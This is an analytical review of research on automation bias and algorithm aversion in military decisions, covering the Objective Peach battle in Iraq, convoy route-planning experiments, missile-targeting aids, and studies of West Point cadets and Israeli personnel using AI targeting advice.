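Objective Peach was the US Army's code name for a bridge over the Euphrates about 30 kilometres southwest of Baghdad. MIT Technology Review tells the story mainly through Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone, whose battalion captured the bridge on 2 April 2003. That night he placed his men in a defensive position on the far side and waited for reinforcements. He received one intercepted communication, which reported a single Iraqi brigade moving south from the airport. Three brigades attacked at three in the morning, with 25 to 30 tanks, 70 to 80 armoured personnel carriers and between 5,000 and 10,000 soldiers. Marcone had about 1,000 soldiers, 30 tanks and 14 Bradley fighting vehicles. The Americans won easily, helped by better training and equipment and by air support.

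US forces had hundreds of airborne and satellite sensors over Iraq, and the Iraqi force was large and conventional, the kind those sensors should have detected most easily. Much of the trouble was getting information to the front. Images and other large files went through microwave relays that had to be stationary and within sight of one another, but the convoys were moving fast and spreading out. One brigade intelligence officer said his unit had to stop, put up an antenna and try to download what it could, and that its computers then froze for 10 to 12 hours at a time. Meanwhile, headquarters in Qatar and Kuwait at times received so much data that they had to refuse some of it.

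None of this meets the test for automation bias. An omission error would require Marcone to have relied on the lack of warnings on the network as a sign that no large force was coming. By his own account, he knew that he had almost no information about the enemy, and he prepared for an attack. No contrary evidence reached him either. He thought somebody above him might have known more, but a battalion commander whose data link didn't work had no access to a report held at a distant headquarters.

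The intercept is a slightly harder case. It mentioned one brigade when three were coming, and a commander who prepared for only one could have lost his battalion. The article doesn't say that Marcone did this. Even if he had, he would have been acting on the only report he had. The failure at Objective Peach was in collecting and delivering information, and training officers to question their screens would not have prevented it.

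In three cases during the same campaign, Iraqi forces attacked US vehicles that had stopped to receive intelligence. Walter Perry, a Rand Corporation researcher studying the campaign, told the magazine that many soldiers lost patience with the network and switched it off. This was probably sensible, and it would be unfair to call it algorithm aversion, because stopping exposed them to attack and often got them nothing. The evidence is second-hand, as it comes from a researcher's summary of what soldiers had told Rand. These soldiers behaved very differently from troops who trusted software over their own judgement, but both accounts could be true, because soldiers who abandon a network that freezes may still defer to a later tool that works.

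Reliance on the sensors served US forces well on other days. During a sandstorm in late March, a US radar plane detected an Iraqi Republican Guard unit manoeuvring near American troops, and bombers attacked it with satellite-guided weapons that didn't need good visibility. Troops on the ground could see very little, so a commander who insisted on visual confirmation would have disregarded the best evidence he had.

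The article gives more reason to suspect over-reliance in the Pentagon than at the bridge. Many officials there had become convinced that the new technology would let them fight the war with a much smaller force. Front-line commanders' complaints of poor information after the 1991 Gulf War had given them some warning, though experts hoped that the newer systems would do better. The officials were over-confident in a technology, but this doesn't fit the definition of automation bias, because they were betting on future equipment and had no machine output to follow. The bet also had serious defenders, including Art Cebrowski, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation. He accepted that some troops had lacked information they needed, but argued that heavy tanks need larger supply convoys, which the enemy can attack instead.

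## Experiments on choosing a route with a machine's advice

In route-choice experiments, researchers can record the details that are missing from the Iraq claim. US Air Force and Army laboratories ran several such experiments between 2011 and 2022, and a university team ran others. The aids were static maps, scripted messages and simulated planners, so the results are older and come from simpler tools than a soldier might use today.

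### A map against an intelligence officer

In the computer exercise Convoy Leader, a participant chooses a military convoy's route through a hostile city after receiving conflicting advice from a map and a human adviser. *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, a 2016 paper from North Carolina State University by Pearson, Welk and colleagues, describes the exercise. The map shows three routes and marks known enemy territory and the sites of past roadside bombs. The researchers treat the route that passes the fewest bomb sites and the least enemy territory as the map's recommendation. In a 30-second video, an intelligence officer recommends a second route, using information he obtained separately. Neither source recommends the third route.

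The researchers count participants who take the first route as relying on the machine, those who take the second as relying on the human, and those who take the third as relying on their own reasoning. They did not score any route as correct, so these labels show whose advice people followed but not whether they chose well. Someone who followed the map may have deferred to it too readily or may have rightly judged it the better source.

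The map also contains no recommendation. Anyone can count the bomb sites to see which road has the fewest, which looks more like weighing evidence than deferring to a machine. Pearson and colleagues concede that the map was not true automation because it did not take over the task.

Trusting a human over a machine can be a mistake. Pearson and colleagues give the example of a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane that collided in 2002. Automated warning systems told one crew to descend and the other to climb. The crew told to climb instead obeyed an air traffic controller who had told them to descend, apparently without knowing the other plane's path.

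In *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, Lyons and Stokes (2011) report the original Convoy Leader study, which had 40 participants. They created low-, moderate- and high-risk scenarios by changing how exposed the routes were to attack. Participants followed the human adviser less often when the risk was higher, which suggests they relied more on the map. Yet participants reported no difference in how much they intended to rely on each source.

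This Convoy Leader result comes closest to the Iraq claim, but it can be explained without bias. If the adviser's route had more bomb sites in the riskier scenarios, participants had better reason to avoid it and were right to give the map more weight. Pearson and colleagues add that the sample was small and that the adviser may have been inconsistent across scenarios, which could have changed how much participants trusted him.

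Lyons and Stokes also started from earlier findings that people see automated tools as more accurate than humans. That assumption looks less secure now that newer research has contradicted the idea that people expect automation to be nearly perfect, as Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*.

Pearson and colleagues gave the exercise to 126 undergraduates, each of whom made one choice in an online survey. Some saw the map first, some the officer's advice first, and the rest saw both at once. The researchers expected more people to follow the officer than the map. Slightly more did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

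The students' questionnaires seem to contradict Lyons and Stokes. Students who felt the situation was riskier trusted the officer more, and their trust in the map did not depend on how risky they felt it was. But Lyons and Stokes changed the risk and watched what people chose, while Pearson and colleagues asked people how they felt after choosing. A student who had just sent a convoy down the officer's route might have rated him more highly for that reason. Students who reported more workload also trusted the map less, but their answers to the workload questions agreed poorly with one another, which makes this finding less reliable.

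### Special operations members and the third route

*Leading the Convoy* compared 126 students, apparently the same ones, with 29 special operations members taking courses at a US Army base. A larger share of the soldiers chose the route that neither source recommended. A larger share of the students followed the map, but that difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.11), and the two groups followed the officer about equally often.

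The soldiers' preference for the third route is an interesting but fragile result. Because the researchers ran three tests, they set a stricter cut-off than usual, p = 0.0125. The result was p = 0.011, and it would have missed the cut-off if one soldier had chosen differently. The soldiers' average age was 38 and the students' was 19, so age, as well as military experience, could explain some of the difference.

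Whether the soldiers were right to reject both sources depends on what they knew. Suppose the map and the officer each pick the safest of the three routes 60 per cent of the time, err independently, and when wrong are equally likely to pick either of the other two routes. When they disagree, each has a 3 in 7 chance of being right, and the third route has a 1 in 7 chance of being the safest. A soldier should then take the third route only if his own evidence favours it over each of the others by more than three to one.

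An experienced soldier might have such evidence. He may suspect that a road has few recorded bombs because few patrols have used it, which is a reason to doubt the map's recommended route. He may also have reasons to doubt an intelligence officer who gives confident advice about a city in 30 seconds. If he has no such reasons, he has rejected two useful sources, and his rejection of the map's advice is algorithm aversion. The experiment can't distinguish these cases because nobody scored the routes.

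People outside the military have also ignored both human and automated advisers. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, participants screened X-ray images with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. They often disregarded advice they could have used from both, a pattern called disuse.

*Leading the Convoy* also reports that the soldiers perceived much less risk than the students, with a mean of 3.14 against 4.52, but these figures are probably mislabelled. *In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016), a second paper on the student experiment, gives 4.52, with the same spread, as the students' general willingness to trust, and 3.08 as their perceived risk. It describes the risk scale as having five points. Answers on such a scale can't have a mean of 4.52 and so wide a spread, and the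 soldiers' answers are also too widely spread for a mean of 3.14. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the two groups perceived different amounts of risk, and it can't explain why more of the soldiers took the third route.

### How much an operator can see

Convoy Leader participants had only one map to read. A real route planner can display a single colour for each road or a screen full of figures, and the choice affects whether users can check its advice. Wright, Boyce and colleagues (2015) tested this in two experiments for the US Army Research Laboratory, reported in *The Effect of Information Level on Human-Agent Interaction for Route Planning*. They recruited 60 participants for each experiment through the University of Central Florida and paid them $15 an hour.

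The participants guided a team of soldiers on foot through a simulated city. At each of ten points the simulation paused and offered three routes. In the first experiment, participants had to reach the end as quickly as possible with at least 5 units of soldier energy left. In the second, the team also had a robot, which had to finish with at least 10 units each of battery and fuel.

One group saw each route colored red, yellow or green, according to how much energy or time it would take. A second group also saw the exact figures, in a text box and a bar graph. A third group saw all of that and a forecast of how much would be left at the end if they kept choosing similar routes.

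In the first experiment the extra information made no significant difference to how long people took or how much energy they used, and everybody met the target. The robot made the task harder, and the groups then separated:

| What participants saw in the second experiment | Average total decision time | Missed a robot target (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 92 seconds | 12 |
| Colours and exact figures | 158 seconds | 5 |
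| Colours, exact figures and forecast | 183 seconds | 3 |

The colours-only group took about nine seconds per decision, half as long as the group with the most information, and failed four times as often. A green road might have meant low energy use, a short journey or both, and participants who saw only the colours could not look up how much fuel the robot would burn on it. Their failures were therefore not necessarily due to laziness or too much trust.

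As the display showed more information, participants disagreed more about which part of it was most helpful. Most did not find the forecast useful, perhaps because the researchers had not trained them well enough to read it. On average, participants used about 82 units of the soldiers' energy when they could have used 95, but a third of them let the robot run too low. Wright and colleagues think the participants had decided that the soldiers mattered more than the robot, although the instructions did not rank the goals.

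The advice in these experiments was accurate, as far as Wright and colleagues describe it, so participants had no bad recommendations to follow. The results are about how people handle information, and are relevant to over-reliance only because a person who sees a colour but no figures cannot catch an error in the colour.

### When the route advice is wrong

A later Army study, *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), included the errors missing from the earlier one. Its 60 participants, whose average age was 21, supervised a simulated convoy of a crewed vehicle, a ground robot and a drone. Icons on a map showed possible trouble on the planned road, such as an enemy threat, fog or heavy traffic. A software agent called RoboLeader then suggested a detour, which the participant had to accept or reject. Meanwhile, participants watched camera feeds for armed people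 and answered questions from their headquarters.

Each participant received 18 suggestions, six of them wrong, over three half-hour missions. When a suggestion was wrong, messages from headquarters gave the participant a reason to stay on the original road, such as news that the danger had passed. Participants therefore had evidence against the bad advice on the same screen as the advice, which a test for automation bias requires.

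The first group saw only the suggestion. The second also saw the agent's reason, and the third saw the reason and how many hours old the agent's information was.

| What the agent gave | Wrong suggestions accepted, average out of 6 | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 54% |
| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | 19% |
| Suggestion, reason and age of the information | 2.65 | 44% |

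The first figure, an average of 3.25 wrong suggestions accepted out of six, seems more likely to reflect a mix of people who approved everything and people who checked than a group that was guessing. Six of the 20 people in that group accepted all six wrong suggestions, which somebody tossing a coin each time would do only once in 64 attempts. Tossing a coin would also lead to about three acceptances on average, so the average alone doesn't reveal the split. A commander who knew only the average might retrain the whole unit when about a third of it needed the training.

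Participants also had some reason to accept every suggested detour. The researchers had told them that the detour was at least as safe as the original road, and in this first experiment gave them no other information about it. As far as they knew, accepting a wrong suggestion sent the convoy on a needless detour but put nobody in extra danger. Since the camera feeds and messages were competing for their attention, accepting every detour was an easy way to stay safe. The experiment shows that people followed advice that the evidence on their screens contradicted, but it probably overstates how often they would do so if the detour might itself be mined.

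Giving participants the agent's reason helped a great deal, but adding the age of the information undid much of the benefit. Wright and colleagues suggest that the extra detail was ambiguous and began to overwhelm people. Knowing that a report is four hours old is little help to someone who doesn't know how quickly the danger changes. In a second experiment, participants could see possible trouble on both roads, and the agent's reasons made little difference to how many wrong suggestions they accepted.

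RoboLeader's suggestions were either right or wrong, but other planning aids produce a partly good plan for the user to improve. In *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman (2022) studied an aid of this kind with 247 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Two of the three researchers worked at the Air Force Research Laboratory, but the task was civilian. Participants assigned lorries to delivery regions to maximise revenue, and each lorry could cover only a limited number of regions.

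A different simulated aid proposed a plan for each of four maps, and participants could revise each plan. One aid's plan was the best possible, and the others were worth 80, 60 and 40 per cent of the best. Participants made significantly better final plans with the perfect aid than with any of the other three. They also trusted the perfect aid more than the worst one and tended to rank the aids by accuracy. Frame and colleagues conclude that people may have stayed too close to a poor plan even when they distrusted the aid that made it.

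The evidence does not quite support that conclusion, because the experiment had no group that planned without an aid. People should do best with a perfect plan, since they only have to leave it unchanged. To show that the poor plans did harm, the researchers would have had to find that unaided people did better than those given poor plans.

Participants seem to have done more than copy the aids' plans. The aid's accuracy explained less than 4 per cent of the variation in their scores on the first two maps and had no significant effect on the last two, whereas accepting every plan unchanged would have given them exactly the aids' scores. Average scores on the four maps ranged from 72.5 to 76.9 per cent, slightly above the four aids' average of 70. These results are compatible with some over-reliance, but also with participants trying to improve the plans and finding it difficult.

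Each participant also received one of four introductions to the aid: no explanation, a written description, a flowchart, or worked tables with notes. Afterwards, 40 per cent ranked the written description first, although slightly more people favoured the tables in their written comments. Participants found the flowchart hardest to understand. Frame and colleagues say in their abstract that the written description also produced the strongest trust, but the paper gives no figures for this. A commander would most want to know whether any of the explanations helped people to repair a bad plan, but the paper does not report this.

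In Frame's study, people who described themselves as familiar with algorithms trusted the aids more and scored worse (familiarity had a correlation of −0.34 with accuracy). Self-described familiarity with route planning showed the same pattern, though more weakly. These results cast doubt on plans to solve the problem by choosing experienced staff. Frame and colleagues think misplaced trust may be the cause, but careless participants may also have both overstated their expertise and rushed the task. Choosing between the two explanations would require a test of actual skill.

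### What happens to the soldier's own knowledge

All these experiments took at most a few hours, but a soldier may use a navigation aid for a year, which can change how well he chooses routes without it. In a 2023 review of existing research, Walters argues that soldiers who lose track of their position also fail to acquire the spatial knowledge they need to navigate by hand. Psychologists call this knowledge a cognitive map, a person's mental picture of how places connect.

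If Walters is right, reliance on the aid will gradually look more justified. In the earlier worked example, a soldier who picks the safer of two roads 75 per cent of the time should overrule an aid whose accuracy has fallen to 60 per cent. A driver who has only ever followed the screen might pick the safer road just 55 per cent of the time, so he should still follow the aid. He would not be showing automation bias, but his unit would have lost its means of noticing that the aid had gone wrong. An experiment with newcomers to a simulated city can't detect this loss, because the participants never had any knowledge of the roads to lose.

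### What the results can say about Iraq

None of the experiments closely reproduces the choice in the Iraq claim, between the software's route and a soldier's own judgement. The participants were mostly students and online workers who had never driven the roads in question, so they had little judgement of their own to weigh against the machine's advice. In Convoy Leader, participants mainly chose between a map and a stranger in a video, whereas a soldier in Iraq might have been comparing the software with the advice of a sergeant he had known for two years.

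The 29 special operations members are the closest match to convoy crews, and their behaviour counts slightly against the claim, since they were more inclined than the students to choose their own route over the machine's. But they were older and probably more experienced than most crews, and they would have known that a wrong choice would not harm a real convoy.

It is hard to predict whether real danger would make people rely more or less on a machine's advice. A driver who might be killed has a strong reason to look for himself, but he is also frightened, tired and short of time. Even within Convoy Leader, Lyons and Stokes linked higher risk to less reliance on the human, while Pearson and colleagues linked it to more trust in the human.

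The Army's 2017 experiment makes one part of the Iraq claim more believable. It shows that some people will approve every reroute a machine proposes, even when a message from their own headquarters gives them reason to refuse. The share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted fell from 54 to 19 per cent when the researchers added the agent's reason to its message. Nobody knows what the software in the Iraq story displayed, so the experiment can't be used to estimate a rate for Iraq.

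## Experiments on identifying targets and planning strikes

Following bad advice about a target may kill someone who posed no threat, whereas following bad advice about a road mainly endangers the soldier and his convoy. Researchers have studied target and strike decisions since the US Navy's work on cruise missiles in the early 2000s. The largest study of military personnel, published in 2026, tested more than 2,000 Israelis. The results conflict on whether people trust machines too much or too little, partly because the researchers measured different things.

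### Redirecting a missile in flight

The Tomahawk is a cruise missile with a range of about 1,000 miles. When the US Navy planned a version that controllers could redirect in flight, its designers had to decide how much of the choice of missile to leave to software. A single strike might involve 128 missiles, and a controller might have only minutes to pick one for a target that had just appeared, such as an anti-aircraft launcher that had begun transmitting. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested one possible aid on 64 students at the University of Virginia.

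Each student twice chose a missile for a new target, using a printed table of missiles and targets. For one of the choices, the table also had circles, shaded from white to black, that showed how well each candidate missile suited the target. Half of the students also had intelligence that the program ranking the missiles could not take into account, and this intelligence made the top-ranked missile the wrong choice.

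Students chose faster with the circles but were not significantly more or less accurate overall. They made more mistakes when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024). Cummings and Guerlain took this as a warning of automation bias and left the ranking out of the next prototype. The software would find suitable missiles, and the controller would choose among them without a recommendation.

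That was a sensible precaution with a million-dollar missile, but the evidence of bias is weak. Good advice probably accounts for part of the difference in mistakes, so students who had the same intelligence but no circles would be a better baseline. They might also have made more mistakes, because combining the intelligence with the table was probably harder than reading the table alone. The p-value is doubtful too, because the test is meant for pairs of answers from the same people, but the right and wrong recommendations seem to have gone to different students.

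### Planning a strike against the clock

Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, studied another part of the Tomahawk planner's job, matching missiles on several ships to a list of missions. They analysed results from 16 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Participants could match the missiles by hand or ask the computer for a plan. The computer's plan always met the fixed requirements, such as the right type of warhead, but a person could usually improve on it.

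All participants had five minutes to plan. In the high-pressure version, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the priorities of the missions, leaving participants 90 seconds to plan again. The odds of using the automation were twice as high in this version (95 per cent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42).

Boussemart and colleagues attribute the increase to time pressure. However, participants in the high-pressure version also had to make a second plan, which gave them another reason to ask for help. The two versions did not differ significantly in the first three and a half minutes, but that is to be expected under either explanation. To separate the explanations, the researchers would have needed a version in which the priorities changed and participants had plenty of time to respond.

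Using the automation more was not a mistake. Performance was not significantly worse under pressure, and the participant with the best score in the high-pressure version trusted the computer's plan and then changed one pair of missiles. Several others said afterwards that they should have used the automation but had been too stressed to think of it. Some participants refused to use it because they had been told by the researchers that its plans were probably not the best possible, and they expected to do better by hand. The experiment therefore provides some evidence of under-use, even among technically minded people who might have been expected to like the software.

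### A survey in nine countries

The next studies were much larger because people could take part online. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including Sweden, Australia, China and Russia, to learn whether people's background in AI affects how they respond to its advice.

They predicted that people with almost no background in AI would distrust it, people with a little would trust it too much, and those with the most would rely on it about as much as its performance justifies. The middle group would know enough to feel informed but not enough to recognise AI's limits. This part of the prediction comes from the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know a little about a subject to overrate their knowledge.

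Participants identified aircraft with advice that supposedly came from an AI system or a human analyst. Horowitz and Kahn report that the results strongly supported their theory, although people with the least experience of AI were only slightly more averse to it. The task's difficulty, people's general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected the results.

The curve seems plausible, but using it to guide training is risky. The survey compared different people at one time, so it does not show that a person who learns more about AI will move along the curve. If people did move along it, a short course could make them worse by taking them from no knowledge to a little.

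Only 25 of the 9,000 people in the survey answered both quiz questions on AI correctly, according to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the later study by Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin. The quiz counted for a fifth of each person's background score. The rest measured how much people had heard about AI and how much experience they had with it, including programming, so someone could score quite highly without understanding how a model fails.

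### The aircraft task at West Point

*What is Human in Judgment?* gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The cadets volunteered from a compulsory course in international relations and received a tiny amount of course credit. About 45 per cent of those invited completed the survey.

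Each participant saw an aircraft and had to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. A guide showed what to look for in the wing taper, wing tips and tail. Participants did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds with either 10 or 7 seconds each. In the five easier rounds they could see enough to work out the right answer, but in harder rounds one of the three features could be completely hidden.

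After the participant's first answer, a supposed team member recommended an answer, and the participant could keep the first one or change it. The researchers varied three things about the recommendation:

- whether it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst
- whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained
- whether the recommendation was right or wrong

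These choices make eight conditions. In the ninth, the control, participants learned that their team could not reach them, and they could not change their answer. The experiment could therefore measure commission errors but not omission errors.

The advice was right in only half of the eight conditions, so on average it was no better than chance. Participants did not know this, and they had reason to expect more from a well-tested adviser. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds with a well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent of rounds with one still in testing. The civilians changed theirs at almost the same rate with both (11.7 and 11.4 per cent).

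*What is Human in Judgment?* presents this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. The cadets did pay attention to something that usually matters, but both kinds of adviser were equally accurate in the experiment, so they were responding to a description of reliability. A company selling a poor system could give the same description. To show calibrated trust, the researchers would need to vary the advisers' accuracy and find that cadets relied more on the better ones.

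The cadets also changed their answers about as often when advised by a human analyst (6.1 per cent) as when advised by an AI (6.5 per cent). The researchers may therefore have measured mostly people's readiness to take advice from anyone.

### Two sets of switching rates

The paper gives two sets of overall rates at which participants changed their answers. The discussion of results gives 6.5 per cent of rounds for cadets and 11.6 per cent for civilians, while the tables of descriptive statistics give 14 and 23 per cent. The lower figures are about half the higher ones for both groups, and the body of the paper does not explain why.

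The totals in the tables match the number of rounds in which participants received advice, so 14 and 23 per cent appear to be the shares of those rounds in which people changed their answers. The lower figures in the text may count only some of the changes, or may divide the changes in each condition by the rounds in several conditions. The comparison between the groups is similar with either set of figures. Cadets changed their answers 61 per cent as often as civilians according to the tables, and 56 per cent as often according to the text.

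Both sets of figures understate how often people changed their answers when an adviser disagreed with them. There were only two possible answers and the advice was right half the time, so it should have agreed with the first answer in about half of the rounds. If people rarely changed an answer that the adviser had just agreed with, the figures in the tables imply that cadets switched in about 28 per cent of disagreements and civilians in about 46 per cent.

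### What the error rates count

The researchers measured errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, because in those rounds participants could check the advice against the picture. They counted it as automation bias when participants followed wrong advice and as algorithm aversion when they rejected correct advice.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Automation bias | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
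| Algorithm aversion | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The cadets' rate of bias was less than half the civilians' (p < 0.001), but the two groups' rates of aversion were almost the same. *What is Human in Judgment?* concludes that aversion was much more common than bias in both groups, and that whatever protected the cadets from bias did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

However, the 9.0 and 3.9 per cent figures understate how often people followed wrong recommendations, because the totals behind them must include rounds in which the AI was right. The 702 civilians had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, so one would expect about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice for civilians, and about 524 for cadets. Both numbers are close to the totals in the table. Since the AI was wrong in only about half of the rounds, the chance of following a wrong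 recommendation was roughly double the figure in the table. A separate analysis in the paper, restricted to rounds with wrong advice, gives 18.2 per cent for civilians and 8.3 per cent for cadets.

The aversion figures have a more serious problem, because they imply that participants did much worse than if they had guessed. A participant could reject right advice only if his first answer was wrong. The advice was right in about half of the rounds. For rejections to make up 45 per cent of all rounds, about nine in ten first answers in that half would have to be wrong, compared with five in ten for someone guessing between two options.

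The count therefore almost certainly includes many rounds in which the participant answered correctly, the AI agreed, and the participant kept the answer. In those rounds, the participant followed the AI's advice rather than rejecting it. The researchers acknowledge a separate problem, that their measure cannot fully distinguish distrust from confidence in one's first answer. Until someone recounts using only rounds in which the AI disagreed with the participant's first answer, the study does not show that aversion was more common than bias, or that cadets were as averse as civilians.

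### Better judgement about AI, or better at the task?

The bias figures are more reliable, but the cadets' lower rate may have little to do with their attitude to machines. In the practice rounds, before they received any advice, cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and civilians 52 per cent, which is hardly better than guessing. Someone who recognises an aircraft has good reason to ignore an adviser who contradicts them, unlike someone who has guessed. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted that people more confident in their own ability would be less influenced by an adviser.

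In a simple model, a participant either recognises the aircraft and ignores contrary advice, or guesses and is right half the time. Under this model, the civilians must have recognised 4 per cent of the aircraft and guessed the rest to score 52 per cent. The cadets must have recognised 54 per cent.

When the AI is wrong, it can mislead only people who guessed and happened to be right. They would have to defer to the AI 38 per cent of the time to produce the civilians' error rate of 18.2 per cent. The last two rows compare the model's predictions, assuming cadets who guessed were just as ready to defer, with what the researchers found.

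| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the aircraft | 4% | 54% |
| Guessed and were right | 48% | 23% |
| Guessed and were wrong | 48% | 23% |
| Predicted errors when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.7% |
| Reported errors when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The predicted figure for cadets is very close to the reported one, although the model assumes that the two groups regard AI in the same way. The model is crude, because people can half-recognise an aircraft and the timed rounds were harder than the practice ones. The difference in skill that the researchers measured is large enough to account for the whole difference in bias, though the model does not prove that it does.

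The researchers tried to allow for skill. Their regression included practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex, and cadets still made significantly fewer bias errors. But a practice score out of five is a poor measure of skill. A person who can identify 77 per cent of aircraft will get three or fewer right out of five about a third of the time. Judging by the spread of scores, luck probably accounted for more than half of the variation within each group. A control this noisy removes only part of the difference in skill, and the rest shows up as an apparent effect of being at West Point.

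A better experiment would train civilians until they identified aircraft as well as the cadets, and then introduce the AI. If the cadets still made half as many bias errors, that would be much better evidence that their education had taught them how to treat a machine's advice. If the difference disappeared, the practical lesson would be to make sure people can do the task themselves before giving them an aid.

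The civilians may also have been less biased than their error rate suggests. A civilian who could not understand the guide could not use the evidence against the AI's advice, even though it was on his screen. It was reasonable for him to defer to an AI that had supposedly been tested extensively.

### Three years apart

The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. In between, ChatGPT and similar chatbots gave many people their first direct experience of AI and its mistakes. *What is Human in Judgment?* gives three reasons for thinking the gap does not matter: the aircraft task has not changed, the average person's knowledge of AI probably has not changed much, and the most important difference between the groups is the cadets' training.

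None of these reasons is entirely convincing. The researchers were measuring whether people would accept an AI's identification of an aircraft, which could easily have changed between 2022 and 2025 even if people's own ability to identify aircraft probably did not. The third reason assumes the answer to the question. The researchers also say that greater exposure to AI tools since 2022 undoubtedly explains some of the cadets' higher scores on AI background.

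The cadets were more sceptical than the civilians about AI's accuracy. Among civilians, the share who agreed that AI is more accurate than humans exceeded the share who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points. Among cadets, the share who disagreed was larger by 6.9 points. Military education could explain the difference, but so could a general change in young people's attitudes after three years of exposure to chatbots. It is hard to say which way the delay would shift behaviour, because people also learned how useful AI can be during those years.

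AI background and beliefs about AI did not significantly predict bias errors in the regression. This slightly weakens the argument that the delay explains the result, at least if the delay worked by changing what people knew or believed about AI. It also weakens the researchers' suggestion that the cadets' familiarity with AI protected them. But the researchers tested only for a straight-line relationship, so they could have missed a curve like the one Horowitz and Kahn proposed.

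The groups differed in other ways too. The civilians came from nine countries, while the cadets attended a selective American academy. The cadets were more likely to be men (72 per cent against 43) and to have studied science or engineering (59 per cent against 36). A new survey of American civilian students would remove the differences in date and country fairly cheaply.

### Shooting at a figure on a screen

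In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers from the Australian Defence Force Academy on a task closer to a firing decision than identifying an aircraft is. They ran the experiments in August and September 2024, before the West Point survey. The West Point researchers describe their survey as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

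Each trainee played a gunner protecting colleagues with a remotely controlled weapon. He watched 12 film clips of about 20 seconds each and could click to shoot a person in them. His orders allowed him to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had boxes and labels like those object-recognition software adds, and some of the labels were wrong.

The labels, even when wrong, made no statistically significant difference to whether trainees made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees relied on what they could see for themselves. The researchers had told them beforehand that the labels could be inaccurate, which may have led some to ignore the labels.

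The trainees were right to ignore the wrong labels, but they needed more help from the correct ones than they took. In one set of clips, a person came out of a cabin carrying either a rifle or a camera. If the published coefficients come from an ordinary logistic model, trainees who saw the clearer footage made the right decision about 93 per cent of the time when the person had a rifle. When the person had a camera, they were right only about 29 per cent of the time and shot the person in the other cases. A label correctly identifying the person as unarmed might have prevented many of these mistakes.

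Dobos and colleagues describe the correct decision in their scenarios as fairly obvious, which is hard to reconcile with these error rates. According to the estimates for the camera clips, the trainees trusted their own sight too much. Ignoring the correct labels was algorithm aversion if those labels were clear and the trainees could have known that the software was good. The warning about inaccurate labels makes this harder to judge, because the trainees could not know how often the labels were wrong.

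The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. Given its margins of error, correct labels could have raised or lowered accuracy on the camera clips by eight or nine percentage points. An effect of that size would matter to an army, so the experiment does not show that labels make no difference.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The largest military study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. Schneier (2026) reproduces the abstract in a blog post, *AI for Military Support*. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of an AI targeting system in military use and tested the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They report "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's recommendations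 reduced this aversion.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) summarises what is evidently the same study, which Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision support system. More detailed information eliminated the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is one study with clear limitations.

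According to the project description in the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the researchers asked whether personnel would defer more to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human assessments because they worry about AI's limitations and about accountability. They therefore do not seem to have designed the study to find aversion.

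According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, each scenario in the second experiment included three pieces of source data, and men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If the comment is accurate, both the source of the intelligence and officers' feelings about the enemy influenced their decisions, and a perfectly reliable AI would not remove the influence of those feelings.

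This study is the strongest evidence so far against the idea that soldiers automatically approve whatever an AI recommends. It tested many military personnel with a system resembling one that armed forces use. The result also fits Shereshevsky's complaint that legal scholars often assume deference to AI without testing for it.

The result only concerns how willing people were to approve strikes, though. Suppose officers review ten proposed strikes that nobody should approve, and they approve seven when a human analyst recommends them and six when an AI does. A researcher comparing the two sources would find aversion to the AI and no extra deference to it. Yet the officers would still have approved six bad strikes on the AI's recommendation, perhaps despite contrary evidence on their screens. The comparison shows which source people trust more, but to find out whether they trust the AI too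 much, researchers need to include recommendations they know to be wrong.

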